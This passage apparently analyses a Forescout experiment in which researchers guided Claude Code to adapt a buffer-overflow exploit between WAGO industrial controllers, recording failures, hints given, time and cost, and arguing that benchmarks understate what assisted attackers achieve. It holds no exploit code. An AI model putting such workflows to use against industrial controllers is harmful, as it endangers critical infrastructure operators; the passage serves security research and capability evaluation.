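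Forescout disclosed more about what people did in its experiment with WAGO controllers. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes how a researcher and Claude Code adapted an exploit for a known buffer overflow from one model of controller to another. Claude had a decompiler and the real controller to test on, so it didn't need emulation. In one early session, Claude misidentified the vulnerable function and produced an exploit that didn't work. In later sessions, it spent a long time on unrelated code.

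The researchers eventually switched to a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger context window, told it to ask for help when unsure about the firmware, and pointed it to the overflow. It then produced a working exploit. The whole effort took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model fees, at least a fifth of what Forescout spent on models for all ten network stacks.

Each of those interventions would change a benchmark score. An agent that had to find the overflow alone might well have failed, and ReproBench would have recorded the first invalid exploit as an unsuccessful run. The assisted result is the relevant one for an attacker with some expertise, who could give the same hints.
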